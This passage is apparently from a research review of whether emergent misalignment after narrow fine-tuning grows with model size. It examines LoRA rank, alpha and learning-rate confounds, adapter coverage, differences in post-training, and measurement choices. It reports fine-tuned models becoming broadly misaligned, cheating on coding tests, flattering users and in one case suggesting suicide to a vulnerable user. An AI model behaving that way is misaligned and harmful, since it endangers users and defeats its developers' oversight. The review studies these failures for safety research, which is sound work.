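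More compute at the shared rate was therefore a poor substitute for a higher rate in the small models, at least up to 104 steps. Compute could still be a cause of the remaining differences between sizes. Matching the 31B model's compute would have taken roughly 620 to 1,380 steps for the 2.3B model, and nobody ran that experiment. Tabacof and Joglekar don't fit a scaling law, because they trained each model only once at each rate and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones.

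The car sales results are even less certain, since each is based on 128 negotiations. Only two of the eight gains are clearly above zero: those of the 12B model at the shared rate and the 2.3B model at the tripled rate. Still, the gain falls as model size increases at the tripled rate but rises overall at the shared rate, a reversal that testing only the shared rate would have missed.

Raising the rate further made the smallest model's gains narrower. At ten times the shared rate, the 2.3B model's score rose by 0.050 overall, but it rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and fell by 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5. The buyers in training had all been GPT models. The model also began including fragments of computer code in 92% of its messages. A higher learning rate therefore doesn't always increase breadth, and it can raise a small model's average score even though the gain depends on which buyer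 the model negotiates with.

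## Adapter rank, scaling and coverage

Most studies of emergent misalignment train a LoRA adapter, and several use almost the same settings. In the original experiments on open models, Betley and colleagues used rank 32 and alpha 64, and adapted every attention and MLP matrix (the two main kinds of weights in a transformer layer). Domingues and colleagues use these settings for all eight of their models, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses them too. Shared settings make studies easier to compare, but they give small and large models quite different adapters.

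### What an equal rank leaves unequal

Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, so that the layer uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it can change the layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. A common variant, rank-stabilized LoRA, divides by the square root of the rank instead:

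$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

At rank 32 and alpha 64, the multiplier in front of $BA$ is 2 with standard scaling ($\alpha/r$) and 11.3 with rank-stabilized scaling ($\alpha/\sqrt{r}$). Two papers can therefore both report "rank 32, alpha 64" but use multipliers that differ more than fivefold. The studies above all use rank-stabilized scaling.

$A$ and $B$ together have $2rd$ entries and $W$ has $d^2$, so the trainable share is $2r/d$. At rank 32, this share is 6.25% for a width of 1,024 and 0.78% for a width of 8,192, although the wider matrix has eight times as many trainable parameters. The table shows three ways to match an 8,192-wide matrix to a 1,024-wide matrix with a rank-32 adapter, which has 65,536 parameters.

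| Held equal | Rank at width 8,192 | Trainable share | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 | 0.78% | 524,288 |
| Share | 256 | 6.25% | 4,194,304 |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 0.10% | 65,536 |

The right choice depends on what limits the adapter. Equal rank is fair if the task needs a fixed number of new directions regardless of the layer's width, and equal share is fair if it needs changes to a fixed fraction of the layer. If the limit is the adapter's capacity to store the training data, both adapters should have the same number of parameters per training example, which means the same total number when both models train on the same data.

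The adapters in these experiments probably have enough capacity to store the training data. Going by Qwen's published layer sizes, even a rank-1 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.4 million parameters, or about 1,400 for each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether rank or the share of parameters trained is the better measure to use when comparing breadth of generalization.

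The choice also matters less for some pairs of models than the formula implies. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have a width of 5,120, and the 7B model has a width of 3,584. A rank-32 adapter trains about 1.1% of the 7B model, 0.9% of the 14B model and 0.8% of the 32B model. The problem is more serious when comparing, for example, a 1B and a 70B Llama model, whose widths differ by a factor of four. Running each size at two or three ranks would show whether the size trend depends on the choice.

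### Changing the rank without changing the learning rate

An experimenter who gives the larger model a higher rank may also have to change its learning rate. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Nan Chen, Soledad Villar and Soufiane Hayou work out how the best learning rate depends on rank.

Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The standard optimizer, Adam, moves each entry by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, however large or small its gradient is. A layer's input has $d$ entries, and the changes to $A$ mostly pull the same way, so each of the $r$ numbers that $A$ passes to $B$ grows to about $\eta d$. The entries of $B$ also change by about $\eta$, and each output adds up $r$ such products. With $\gamma$ for the multiplier in front of $BA$, the change in the output is roughly

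$$\Delta \approx \gamma\, r\, d\, \eta^2$$

For learning to be neither negligible nor unstable, $\Delta$ should stay about the same size at every rank, so the best learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma r d}$. The table shows the predicted effect of raising the rank from 1 to 64 on the same model.

| Multiplier | Change in output at an unchanged rate | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
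| Constant | 64 times as large | 8 times lower |
| $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ | 8 times as large | 2.8 times lower |
| $\alpha/r$ | Unchanged | Unchanged |

These are the paper's two regimes. The best learning rate falls as rank rises in the first and doesn't depend on rank in the second. The abstract describes the first as scaling "inversely with rank", but under the formula the rate falls no faster than the inverse square root of rank. The second regime also arises when $B$ starts random, $A$ starts at zero and the multiplier is constant, and the best rate is then close to the best rate for full fine-tuning.

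In the first regime, an experimenter who varies rank but keeps the learning rate fixed also changes how well the rate suits the adapter. If the rate suited rank 1, the high-rank runs take steps that are too large and may become unstable. If it suited rank 64, the low-rank runs learn too little, and any misalignment that comes with better learning will seem to come from rank. The same problem arises across model sizes when the experimenter equalizes the share. In the earlier example, the wider model gets rank 256 instead of 32. With rank-stabilized scaling, that difference alone lowers its best learning rate by a factor of 1.7.

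The formula depends on the model's width $d$, so the best learning rate differs between model sizes even at equal rank. The formula predicts a best learning rate 2.8 times lower at a width of 8,192 than at 1,024. Thinking Machines fitted exponents of almost zero for Qwen and 0.78 for Llama, on either side of the predicted 0.5, so the width prediction is only a rough guide.

The rank predictions have better support. Chen and colleagues tried a grid of learning rates on language, vision and image-generation models. With a constant multiplier, a fourfold increase in rank roughly halved the best learning rate on most of them. With $\alpha/r$, the best learning rates for different ranks were mostly within a factor of two of each other. However, the three set-ups they tested don't include rank-stabilized scaling, which most of the misalignment studies use. Domingues and colleagues write that rank-stabilized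 scaling with a fixed $\alpha$ gives "rank-matched learning dynamics", but the formula implies a mild mismatch. The mismatch doesn't affect their results, because they use only one rank.

### Alpha is not a second learning rate

Raising alpha seems to have a different effect from raising the learning rate, although experimenters often treat the two as equivalent because alpha multiplies the adapter's whole contribution. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) presents good evidence for this difference from a search over rank, alpha and learning rate with Llama models of 1B and 8B parameters. Raising alpha lowered the best learning rate and brought the model to a lower loss than any learning rate could reach at the original alpha.

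The paper's explanation starts from what one step does to the product of the two matrices:

$$(B+\Delta B)(A+\Delta A) - BA = B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A + \Delta B\,\Delta A$$

The first two terms reduce the loss. The third arises because the two trained matrices are multiplied together, and it may point in any direction. Under Adam, the first two terms grow as $\alpha\eta$ and the third as $\alpha\eta^2$, so raising the learning rate makes the third term a larger part of each step, but raising $\alpha$ doesn't.

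The best alpha grew roughly with the square root of rank. At learning rates typical of full fine-tuning, it was at least 256 in all four combinations of model and dataset, far above the usual defaults of one or two times the rank. These values are for the ordinary $\alpha/r$ scaling. In the rank-stabilized form, an alpha of 64 at rank 32 gives the same multiplier as an ordinary alpha of 362, so the adapter that Domingues and colleagues use is already strongly scaled.

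This partly reduces the earlier concern that their learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is too low for some models. A strong adapter needs a lower rate, and the best rate for full fine-tuning in the alpha experiments was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 1B model, so $10^{-5}$ may be only slightly low. It may still suit some sizes better than others, because the paper's theory also predicts that the best alpha grows with model width.

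It is unclear how much these adapter choices affect behaviour. *Learning Rate Matters* found that plain LoRA and nine proposed improvements came within 1–2% of each other on task performance once each had a suitable learning rate. This suggests a better-chosen adapter may lower the loss without noticeably improving task performance. Neither of the two papers on scaling measures behaviour outside the training domain.

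Some misalignment experiments change rank, alpha, learning rate and coverage together. Following earlier work, Rao and colleagues use a single rank-1 adapter with alpha 256 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Their rank-32 set-up uses alpha 64 and a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, and it covers all the target matrices. A difference in behavior between the two set-ups could therefore come from any of these four settings.

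### Misalignment peaks at a middle rank in one sweep

The theory above is about learning the task, and rank could affect breadth differently. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested an idea from a reading group at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The idea was that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn to write insecure code as a new skill, so the easiest way for it to lower the loss is to strengthen a malicious persona that the model already has and that would write such code. Misalignment should then be highest for adapters of intermediate size, because a very small adapter could hardly change anything and a very large one could learn the skill directly.

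Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell.

Above rank 50, the models learned the task better and became less misaligned. If this holds up, it is an important exception to the pattern that lower loss brings more misalignment. Two models matched on loss could then differ in how broadly they generalize solely because their adapters had different ranks.

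But the evidence is weak, as Cundy says. The misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions, one asking for a wish and the other for a way to make a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns across ranks. The idea also predicts very little misalignment at the highest ranks, but some remained there.

Two technical problems affect the results at high ranks, where the fall occurs. Models with a lower loss more often answered ordinary questions with code, which the judge tends to rate as incoherent, and an answer must be coherent to count as misaligned. For ranks above 192, Cundy also had to compress the weights to 4 bits to fit the model in memory. Either problem could lower the measured rate of misalignment without any change in the model's disposition, though the compression can't explain a fall that begins near rank 50.

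Cundy doesn't give the alpha or learning rate for each rank. If both stayed at the values in the original code, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts 16 times as much change in the output at rank 512 as at rank 2. Larger effective steps could explain why misalignment rises at first, but they are a poor explanation for the later fall, because steps that were too large should have harmed the held-out loss, which kept improving.

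### The size gap depends on the rank

The most relevant experiment for model size comes from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on insecure code at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64, then asked the eight original misalignment questions, sampling 800 answers at each rank. The table gives their results for the 32B model.

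| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% | 5.4% |

The 7B and 14B models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A study using rank 1 would therefore report that the 32B model is at least five times as misaligned as the smaller ones, while one using rank 64 would find no clear difference. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the effect "switches on sharply between 14B and 32B".

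Unequal adapters are an unlikely explanation for the gap at rank 1. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, so equal rank gives them nearly equal shares, and the formula for the best learning rate yields almost the same value for both. This comparison is therefore better evidence for a real effect of size than most comparisons at a fixed rank. However, it covers only one step in size within one model family. The rate of insecure code was also very low, at most 5.4%, so it is hard to say how well the models had learned the task.

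The fall in misalignment at 32B could have more than one cause. Drake and Eberstadt favour Cundy's explanation that a small adapter strengthens an existing persona, while a large one builds a separate skill. As evidence, they compare the models' internal activity with a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. Fine-tuning at rank 1 shifted the model towards misalignment along this direction, and the shift got smaller as rank rose.

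Adapter strength is another possible explanation. Their standard recipe uses alpha 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but it does not apply to the rank experiment. If the rank-1 adapter had a very high alpha, as in Rao and colleagues' set-up, some of its effect could come from alpha. The rank-1 model was also the least coherent, as one would expect from an overly strong adapter. If alpha and the learning rate were the same at every rank, the high-rank adapters would have taken larger effective steps, and step size would be a much worse explanation.

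The results also conflict with Cundy's at low ranks. Cundy found little misalignment at rank 2 and a peak near 50, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1 and a steady decline as rank increased. They used different versions of the 32B model, the coding one and the general one, which may contribute to the conflict. They agree only that misalignment was lower at the highest ranks they tested than at the middle ones.

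Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, so there is no adapter rank to choose, but how much misalignment it produces depends on the training data. Full fine-tuning on insecure code left the 32B model at 0.3% misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a rank-32 adapter. The misalignment did not appear at any of three learning rates or with up to three epochs. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misalignment at 32B and about 24% at 7B.

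The medical result is a problem for the claim that larger models generalize more broadly. Both models became highly misaligned, so the questions and recipe were strong enough to show an effect, and the smaller model was at least as misaligned as the larger one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, by contrast, misalignment correlated with size at 0.90 across twelve models, all trained with rank-32 adapters. The medical result raises the possibility that some of this correlation comes from how adapters work at different sizes, although two sizes from one family are too few to overturn it. Rerunning a few of the twelve models with full fine-tuning would test that possibility.

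### When the adapter misses part of the model

Rank and alpha don't specify which matrices are adapted. Experimenters choose those separately, and the choice can affect how broadly fine-tuning generalizes. For example, training only the last few layers makes unsafe advice spread less outside the training domain, even when the rate of unsafe advice within that domain is the same.

Adapter coverage may explain an outlier in EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on all thirteen datasets, and its average misalignment score rose by 0.001 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Most of the other models rose by between 0.2 and 0.6. Of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, only 16 use ordinary attention to pass information between tokens. The other 48 use a state-space mechanism similar to Mamba's. The adapter covered the MLP matrices in all 64 layers and the attention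 matrices in those 16, but not the state-space components. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapter may therefore have had less effect on this model than on the others.

They consider a training failure unlikely because the adapters converged and were active during the tests, but their check of whether the models learned the trained behaviour suggests that training did fail for Qwen3.8-27B. After training on hallucinated answers, most models hallucinated far more on held-out questions, with scores between 0.48 and 0.995. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.000, and it scored −0.001 after training on sycophancy. The check is coarse, since it uses only 23 questions for one behaviour and 71 for the other, all on subjects absent from the training data. However, Qwen3.8-27B's coherence, refusals and general ability also barely changed, while coherence fell by at least 0.11 in six of the other seven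 models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, whereas a model that resists generalization would learn the narrow behaviour but show it only in the training domain.

Missing attention layers alone probably don't explain such a complete null result. In Qwen2.5-32B, three-quarters of a standard adapter's parameters are in the MLP matrices, and the adapter for Qwen3.8-27B did cover that model's MLP matrices. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment. Gemma-4-31B hardly learned the two trained behaviours either, scoring 0.010 and 0.053, though nobody has proposed a coverage problem for that model.

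A few extra runs could separate the explanations:

- Test Qwen3.8-27B on new questions from the training domain, in exactly the prompt format used for training. A near-zero in-domain rate would mean that there was nothing to generalize.
- Extend the adapter to the state-space parts, or train all the weights, with the data unchanged. If the model then learns the behaviour and spreads it, poor coverage was the cause.
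- Remove the attention adapters from three-quarters of the layers of Qwen3-32B, which did become misaligned under the standard recipe. If its score barely changes, missing attention adapters are not enough to explain the null result.
- Raise the learning rate until Qwen3.8-27B reaches a high in-domain rate, such as 80%. If the out-of-domain rate stays near zero there, the model really does resist generalization.

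The third run is probably the most useful, because it changes only the coverage of a model already known to be susceptible.

Domingues and colleagues find no clear relation between model size and misalignment, but two of their larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, may not have learned the tasks. The rank correlation between size and average score is −0.12 across all eight models and 0.26 without those two. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the benchmark is weak evidence for or against a size trend.

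Domingues and colleagues left out mixture-of-experts models for a related reason. An adapter on one sub-network trains only on the tokens routed to it, so an adapter of a given rank is not the same intervention as in an ordinary model. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the largest models in Schreiber and Goldstein's size trend, are both mixture-of-experts models, so they differ from the smaller Llama models in what the adapter covers as well as in size.

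## Instruction tuning and chat post-training

Developers don't always post-train the large and small models in a family in the same way. An apparent effect of size may therefore come from this earlier training, even when an experimenter fine-tunes both models on the same data with the same adapter.

### Qwen3-8B may be a student of Qwen3-32B

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team trained one such family. Pretraining was nearly the same at every size. All the models trained on the same 36 trillion tokens in the same three stages, although the team set the learning rate and batch size separately for each.

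Post-training was different. The two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, went through four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions to problems in maths, code, logic and science.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. Fine-tuning that added a second mode, in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks, for skills such as following instructions, matching human preferences and using tools.

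The other six models, which range from 0.6B to 30B, were trained by distillation, in which a small model (the student) imitates a larger one (the teacher). The student first trained on the teacher's answers. It then generated its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The team preferred this method for small models because it gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours.

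The teacher was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B, but the team don't specify which they used for each student. Qwen3-8B may therefore have learned its chat behaviour from the 32B model that Chua and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues compared it with. Either way, the two models differ in how they were trained as assistants as well as in size.

This could bias the comparison in either direction. Imitation might produce shallower alignment that narrow fine-tuning easily removes. The 8B model would then look more misaligned than its size warrants, and the measured effect of size would be too small. Alternatively, reinforcement learning might give the 32B model a more unified assistant character, so that changing that character affects answers on every subject. The measured effect would then be too large. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

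Schreiber and Goldstein's Qwen3 results have the same problem. Model size grows roughly eightfold from 4B to 30B and again from 30B to 235B, but most of the rise in misalignment comes in the second step, where post-training also changes from distillation to the full pipeline. Comparing the models from 0.6B to 14B would be fairer, because the Qwen Team distilled all of them.

### Release date

Developers also update a model without changing its size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares the original Qwen3-4B with a July 2025 release, labeled 2507. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to difficult requests with a reference model's, the original had a win rate of 9.5% and the new version 43.4%. The original Qwen3-8B scored 15.5%, so the update made far more difference than doubling the size.

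Arena-Hard measures answer quality, not safety, but a change this large makes it unwise to treat the two releases as the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein list their smallest model only as "Qwen3-4B-Instruct". If they used the July version, the original technical report's description of distillation may not apply.

Newer and larger models may also have had more safety training, since developers learn from earlier failures and tend to take the most care with their flagship products. This is hard to check because companies rarely publish how much safety training each model received. Differences in safety training could affect the comparisons between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were developed over several years as training practices changed.

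One experiment suggests that refusal training, at least, makes little difference. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its developers had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data, then trained it to answer every request. Before narrow fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

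Comparing these two versions is a better test than comparing two released models, because both versions come from the same model. But the helpful-only version was still a chat assistant, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from the rest of post-training. The experiment also covers only one model size.

### Base and instruct models

Comparing a base model with its instruct version tests the effect of post-training as a whole. Schreiber and Goldstein trained four such pairs on insecure and secure code. The table gives the effect of insecure code relative to secure code for each random seed, in points on their ten-point alignment scale. Positive numbers mean insecure code left the model less aligned.

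| Pair | Base model | Post-trained model | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 0.07 (one seed) | 0.22, 0.18 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, base and instruct | 0.34, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.24 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.99, 2.06 | 0.33, −0.37 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base and post-trained | 1.34, 2.29 | 3.06, 4.42 | +1.9 |

Post-training is associated with a much larger effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 and a much smaller one in the 70B Llama models. Two seeds of the same model can differ by as much as 1.4 points, so the Qwen difference could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the DeepSeek and Llama-70B differences. Both also exceed the 1.1-point rise from 4B to 235B among the Qwen3 instruct models. Differences in post-training are therefore large enough to create or hide a size trend, and the direction of the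 bias depends on the developer.

Comparing only the base models removes this problem, because none of the four had chat post-training. Their average effects rise with size, from 0.07 at 8B to 0.67 at 30B, 1.5 at 70B and 1.8 at 671B. If size had no effect, the chance of the four falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

This is some of the best evidence in the study that the size trend isn't an artefact of post-training, but it covers only four models from three developers. The order also holds only when size is measured in total parameters. By active parameters, Qwen3-30B-Base is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is smaller than Llama-3.1-70B.

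In the post-trained open models, by contrast, average effects are all below 0.3 up to 120B, then jump to 1.1 at 235B and 3.7 at 671B. The threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest at around 200B might apply only to post-trained models, since fine-tuning on insecure code had already affected the 70B base model considerably.

Post-training may also delay misalignment. In the medical runs, the three base models that had a safe checkpoint had made an average of 14% of their progress in training loss by that checkpoint, compared with 48% for the eight post-trained models. Some of this difference is probably unrelated to alignment, because a base model also has to learn the form of a chat answer, which affects how quickly its loss falls. The difference in training steps was small, with averages of 2.3 for the base models and 3.5 for the post-trained models.

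"Base" is also a slightly misleading label for recent models. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3, including question-and-answer text and instructions. Qwen3's base models were therefore trained on a lot of assistant-like text before post-training, and the amount of such text may differ between developers.

### Asking a base model the same questions

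Betley and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with its instruct version in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. After training on code, the base model answered every question with more code, so the usual test questions didn't work. The researchers instead embedded each question in a program for a Flask (Python) website and had the model continue it. Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while those trained on secure code did not.

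The base models also had a higher rate than the instruct models in the same Flask setting. Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers, because insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart there. For example, one answer was a script that makes a web page display "join my cult", which could count as either.

They also filtered the base models' answers more strictly for coherence, discarding those that scored below 95 out of 100, whereas the cut-off for other models was 50. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that are misaligned, so the stricter filter could have raised it if misaligned answers were more coherent than the rest, or lowered it if they were less coherent.

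Betley and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not depend on a developer's particular post-training techniques. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that misalignment can occur without post-training. Post-training may still affect how much misalignment occurs, as the gap between their base and instruct models suggests.

Speaker labels also matter a great deal. Slides from the team's conference talk on *Emergent Misalignment* give results, apparently for base models, with two sets of labels. With "User_1" and "User_2", models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 5.6% of the time. With "User" and "Assistant", the rate was 58.2%. For models trained on secure code, the rates were 1.6% and 2.6%, respectively.

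A likely explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model how an AI assistant character talks, and fine-tuning on insecure code changes that character in particular. Post-training would then strengthen a character that already exists. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of both pretrained and instruct models on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict the later alignment scores from either set of recordings. Some of what determines the outcome is therefore present before post-training.

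A size comparison of base models should keep the labels the same across sizes and ideally test both formats. A small base model may represent the concept of an assistant less well, so the gap between sizes could depend on the word "Assistant".

Developers may also specialize a model before chat training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in the coding variants of the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. That claim now looks too strong, since Drake and Eberstadt found clear misalignment in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Even so, comparing a 32B coding model with a 7B general one would confound size with type of training.

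### Better-aligned models lose more alignment

Perhaps larger models become more misaligned because better post-training gives them more alignment to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein tested part of this idea by comparing each model's alignment before fine-tuning with how much it changed during training on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60, with or without controlling for size, so models that began better aligned tended to lose more. In the main text, they take this as a sign that emergent misalignment is the erosion of existing alignment.

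However, starting alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure versions of a model. That correlation was only −0.15 ($p = 0.50$). The two results are compatible because the total loss has two parts. Let $A_0$ be a model's starting alignment, $A_S$ its alignment after training on secure code and $A_I$ its alignment after training on insecure code:

$$A_0 - A_I = (A_0 - A_S) + (A_S - A_I)$$

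The term $A_0 - A_S$ is the damage from training on code of any kind, and $A_S - A_I$ is the extra damage from the code being insecure. Suppose one model starts at 9 and falls to 8 after training on secure code and 7 after training on insecure code, while another starts at 7 and falls to 6.9 and 5.9. The first loses 2 points in total and the second loses 1.1, but the code being insecure accounts for 1 point of the loss in both.

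Together, the correlations suggest that well-aligned models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general, rather than to insecure code in particular. Schreiber and Goldstein reach the same conclusion in their limitations section. This conclusion weakens the erosion account in their main text and makes starting alignment a poor explanation for their size trend, because that trend is in the gap between insecure-code and secure-code results.

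Even the general sensitivity may be partly a statistical artefact. The starting score appears in both of the quantities being correlated, since the change is the final score minus the starting score. If the starting and final scores vary equally across models and have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the starting score and the change is

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

If the final score were uncorrelated with the starting score ($\rho = 0$), this would give a correlation of −0.71. The observed −0.60 therefore doesn't prove that good alignment makes a model fragile, and controlling for size doesn't remove the problem. A model near the top of the scale also has more room to fall. The insecure–secure gap is calculated without the starting score, so it avoids this artefact.

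The null result is also limited. The published $p$-values are consistent with a sample of 23 runs, which counts runs that start from the same model with different seeds as independent evidence. Even if all 23 runs were independent, the data would be compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.53 to 0.28.

A starting score also doesn't measure how a model was post-trained. Two models could both score 9 before fine-tuning, one after brief training to imitate a teacher model and the other after months of reinforcement learning. The results make starting alignment a less likely confounder, but post-training could still confound the comparison in other ways.

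### Earlier fine-tuning can broaden later fine-tuning

Post-training could also affect how widely later training spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether a habit learned under one system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, also appears under others. For example, they trained models to mention goblins while the system prompt told them to be a playful mentor, then checked for goblins under other prompts. They define narrowness as the habit's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, so a low number means the habit spread widely.

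One proposed explanation for why some trained habits spread to other prompts is that a model has a default assistant persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, training under a prompt that calls up something close to that persona changes the shared part, so the habit spreads, while a habit trained under a very different character stays with that character. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, the trained behaviour tended to stay narrower when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was further from its activity under no prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

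They also trained models in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under a specific one. In every combination they tried, the first stage made the effects of the second spread more widely. When both stages trained the goblin habit, average narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The table covers the runs where both stages trained the same habit, and gives each habit's average rate under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

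| Habit | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Much of the breadth after both stages was already present after the first. For cheating, the second stage added only 6.5 points. Combinations whose stages taught different habits are more convincing, because the first stage didn't teach the habit that later spread. For example, sycophancy's narrowness was 20.7 points when trained alone and 7.4 points after a first stage on goblins.

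In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught the model no habit in the first stage. They trained it to respond to ordinary web text under the playful-mentor prompt as it would have with no prompt. When they later taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5. A control that aligned two unrelated characters raised narrowness to 26.0. But the same control lowered narrowness for sycophancy from 26.0 to 16.9, so some of the change may be unrelated to the default persona.

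Chat post-training is an earlier, very long round of fine-tuning. If developers give their large models more of it in the default assistant format, later narrow fine-tuning could spread further in those models even if size has no effect. This is speculative. Zhao and colleagues measured spread across system prompts rather than across subjects, and they did not compare sizes. Their two models have 4B and 8B parameters and come from different families.

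### Giving every size the same post-training

To separate the effects of size and post-training, a study would need to take base models of several sizes from one family, give them all the same post-training, and then fine-tune them on the narrow task. No published study seems to have done this. Schreiber and Goldstein used base models, which have had no post-training, and the helpful-only GPT-4o experiment varies post-training at only one size.

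Ordinary reinforcement learning would not give a large and a small model the same post-training data, because each model trains on its own answers. Training every size on a fixed set of example answers, then on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, would avoid this. The examples should come from people or from a model outside the family, so that no model learns from a larger one in its family. Each size would also need a suitable learning rate for post-training, for the same reasons as in narrow fine-tuning.

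At each size, the experiment would compare four starting points:

- the base model
- the base model after the full common recipe
- the base model after a quarter of the common recipe
- the developer's own chat model

If breadth of generalization rises with size from all four starting points, post-training isn't the explanation. If it rises only among the developers' chat models, unequal post-training is probably responsible. If it rises after the common recipe but not among the base models, size affects breadth through what a model learns in post-training. That learning would be a mediator rather than a confounder, because larger models may learn more from the same examples. The shortened recipe shows whether the amount of post-training matters at a fixed size.

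The experiment would need more seeds than most of this literature uses. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs, the effect for a given model typically had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across seeds. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference between two sizes with 80% power takes about five seeds per size, and detecting a half-point difference takes about eighteen. The largest models would need more, since their results varied most across seeds.

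The Allen Institute for AI has already used Tülu 3, its openly published post-training pipeline, to make chat models from the Llama-3.1 base models at 8B, 70B and 405B, changing some settings between sizes. Training those chat models, their base versions and Meta's chat versions on insecure and secure code would cover three of the four starting points without new post-training.

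## Starting behaviour, coherence filters and other effects of measurement

Even if a large and a small model have had the same training and learned the narrow task equally well, the way a researcher turns thousands of answers into one number for each model can favour one size. Small models often behave worse before fine-tuning, for example, which leaves them less room to get worse. They may also ramble more, and most studies discard rambling answers.

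### Starting rates and headroom

Headroom is the room a behaviour has to increase above its starting rate. A model that already flatters its users 90% of the time can get worse by only 10 percentage points, whatever the fine-tuning does to it. One correction is to divide the change by the headroom:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

The table applies this to two invented models that both get worse by 20 points. The last column uses the probit scale from Mukherjee and colleagues' line.

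| Model | Before | After | Raw change | Headroom-normalized change | Change in probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Large | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 0.22 | 0.76 |

The two models changed equally in raw points, but the small one changed more after headroom normalization and the large one changed more on the probit scale. All three calculations are correct, but each rests on a different assumption about what fine-tuning does. If fine-tuning turns each previously acceptable answer bad with probability $q$ and leaves the bad ones alone, the rate of bad answers afterwards is $\text{before} + q(1-\text{before})$, and the headroom formula gives $q$. If fine-tuning instead shifts some underlying tendency by a fixed amount, the probit scale is the better choice. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so a size trend that appears on only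 one scale is weak evidence.

### What EMERGE found

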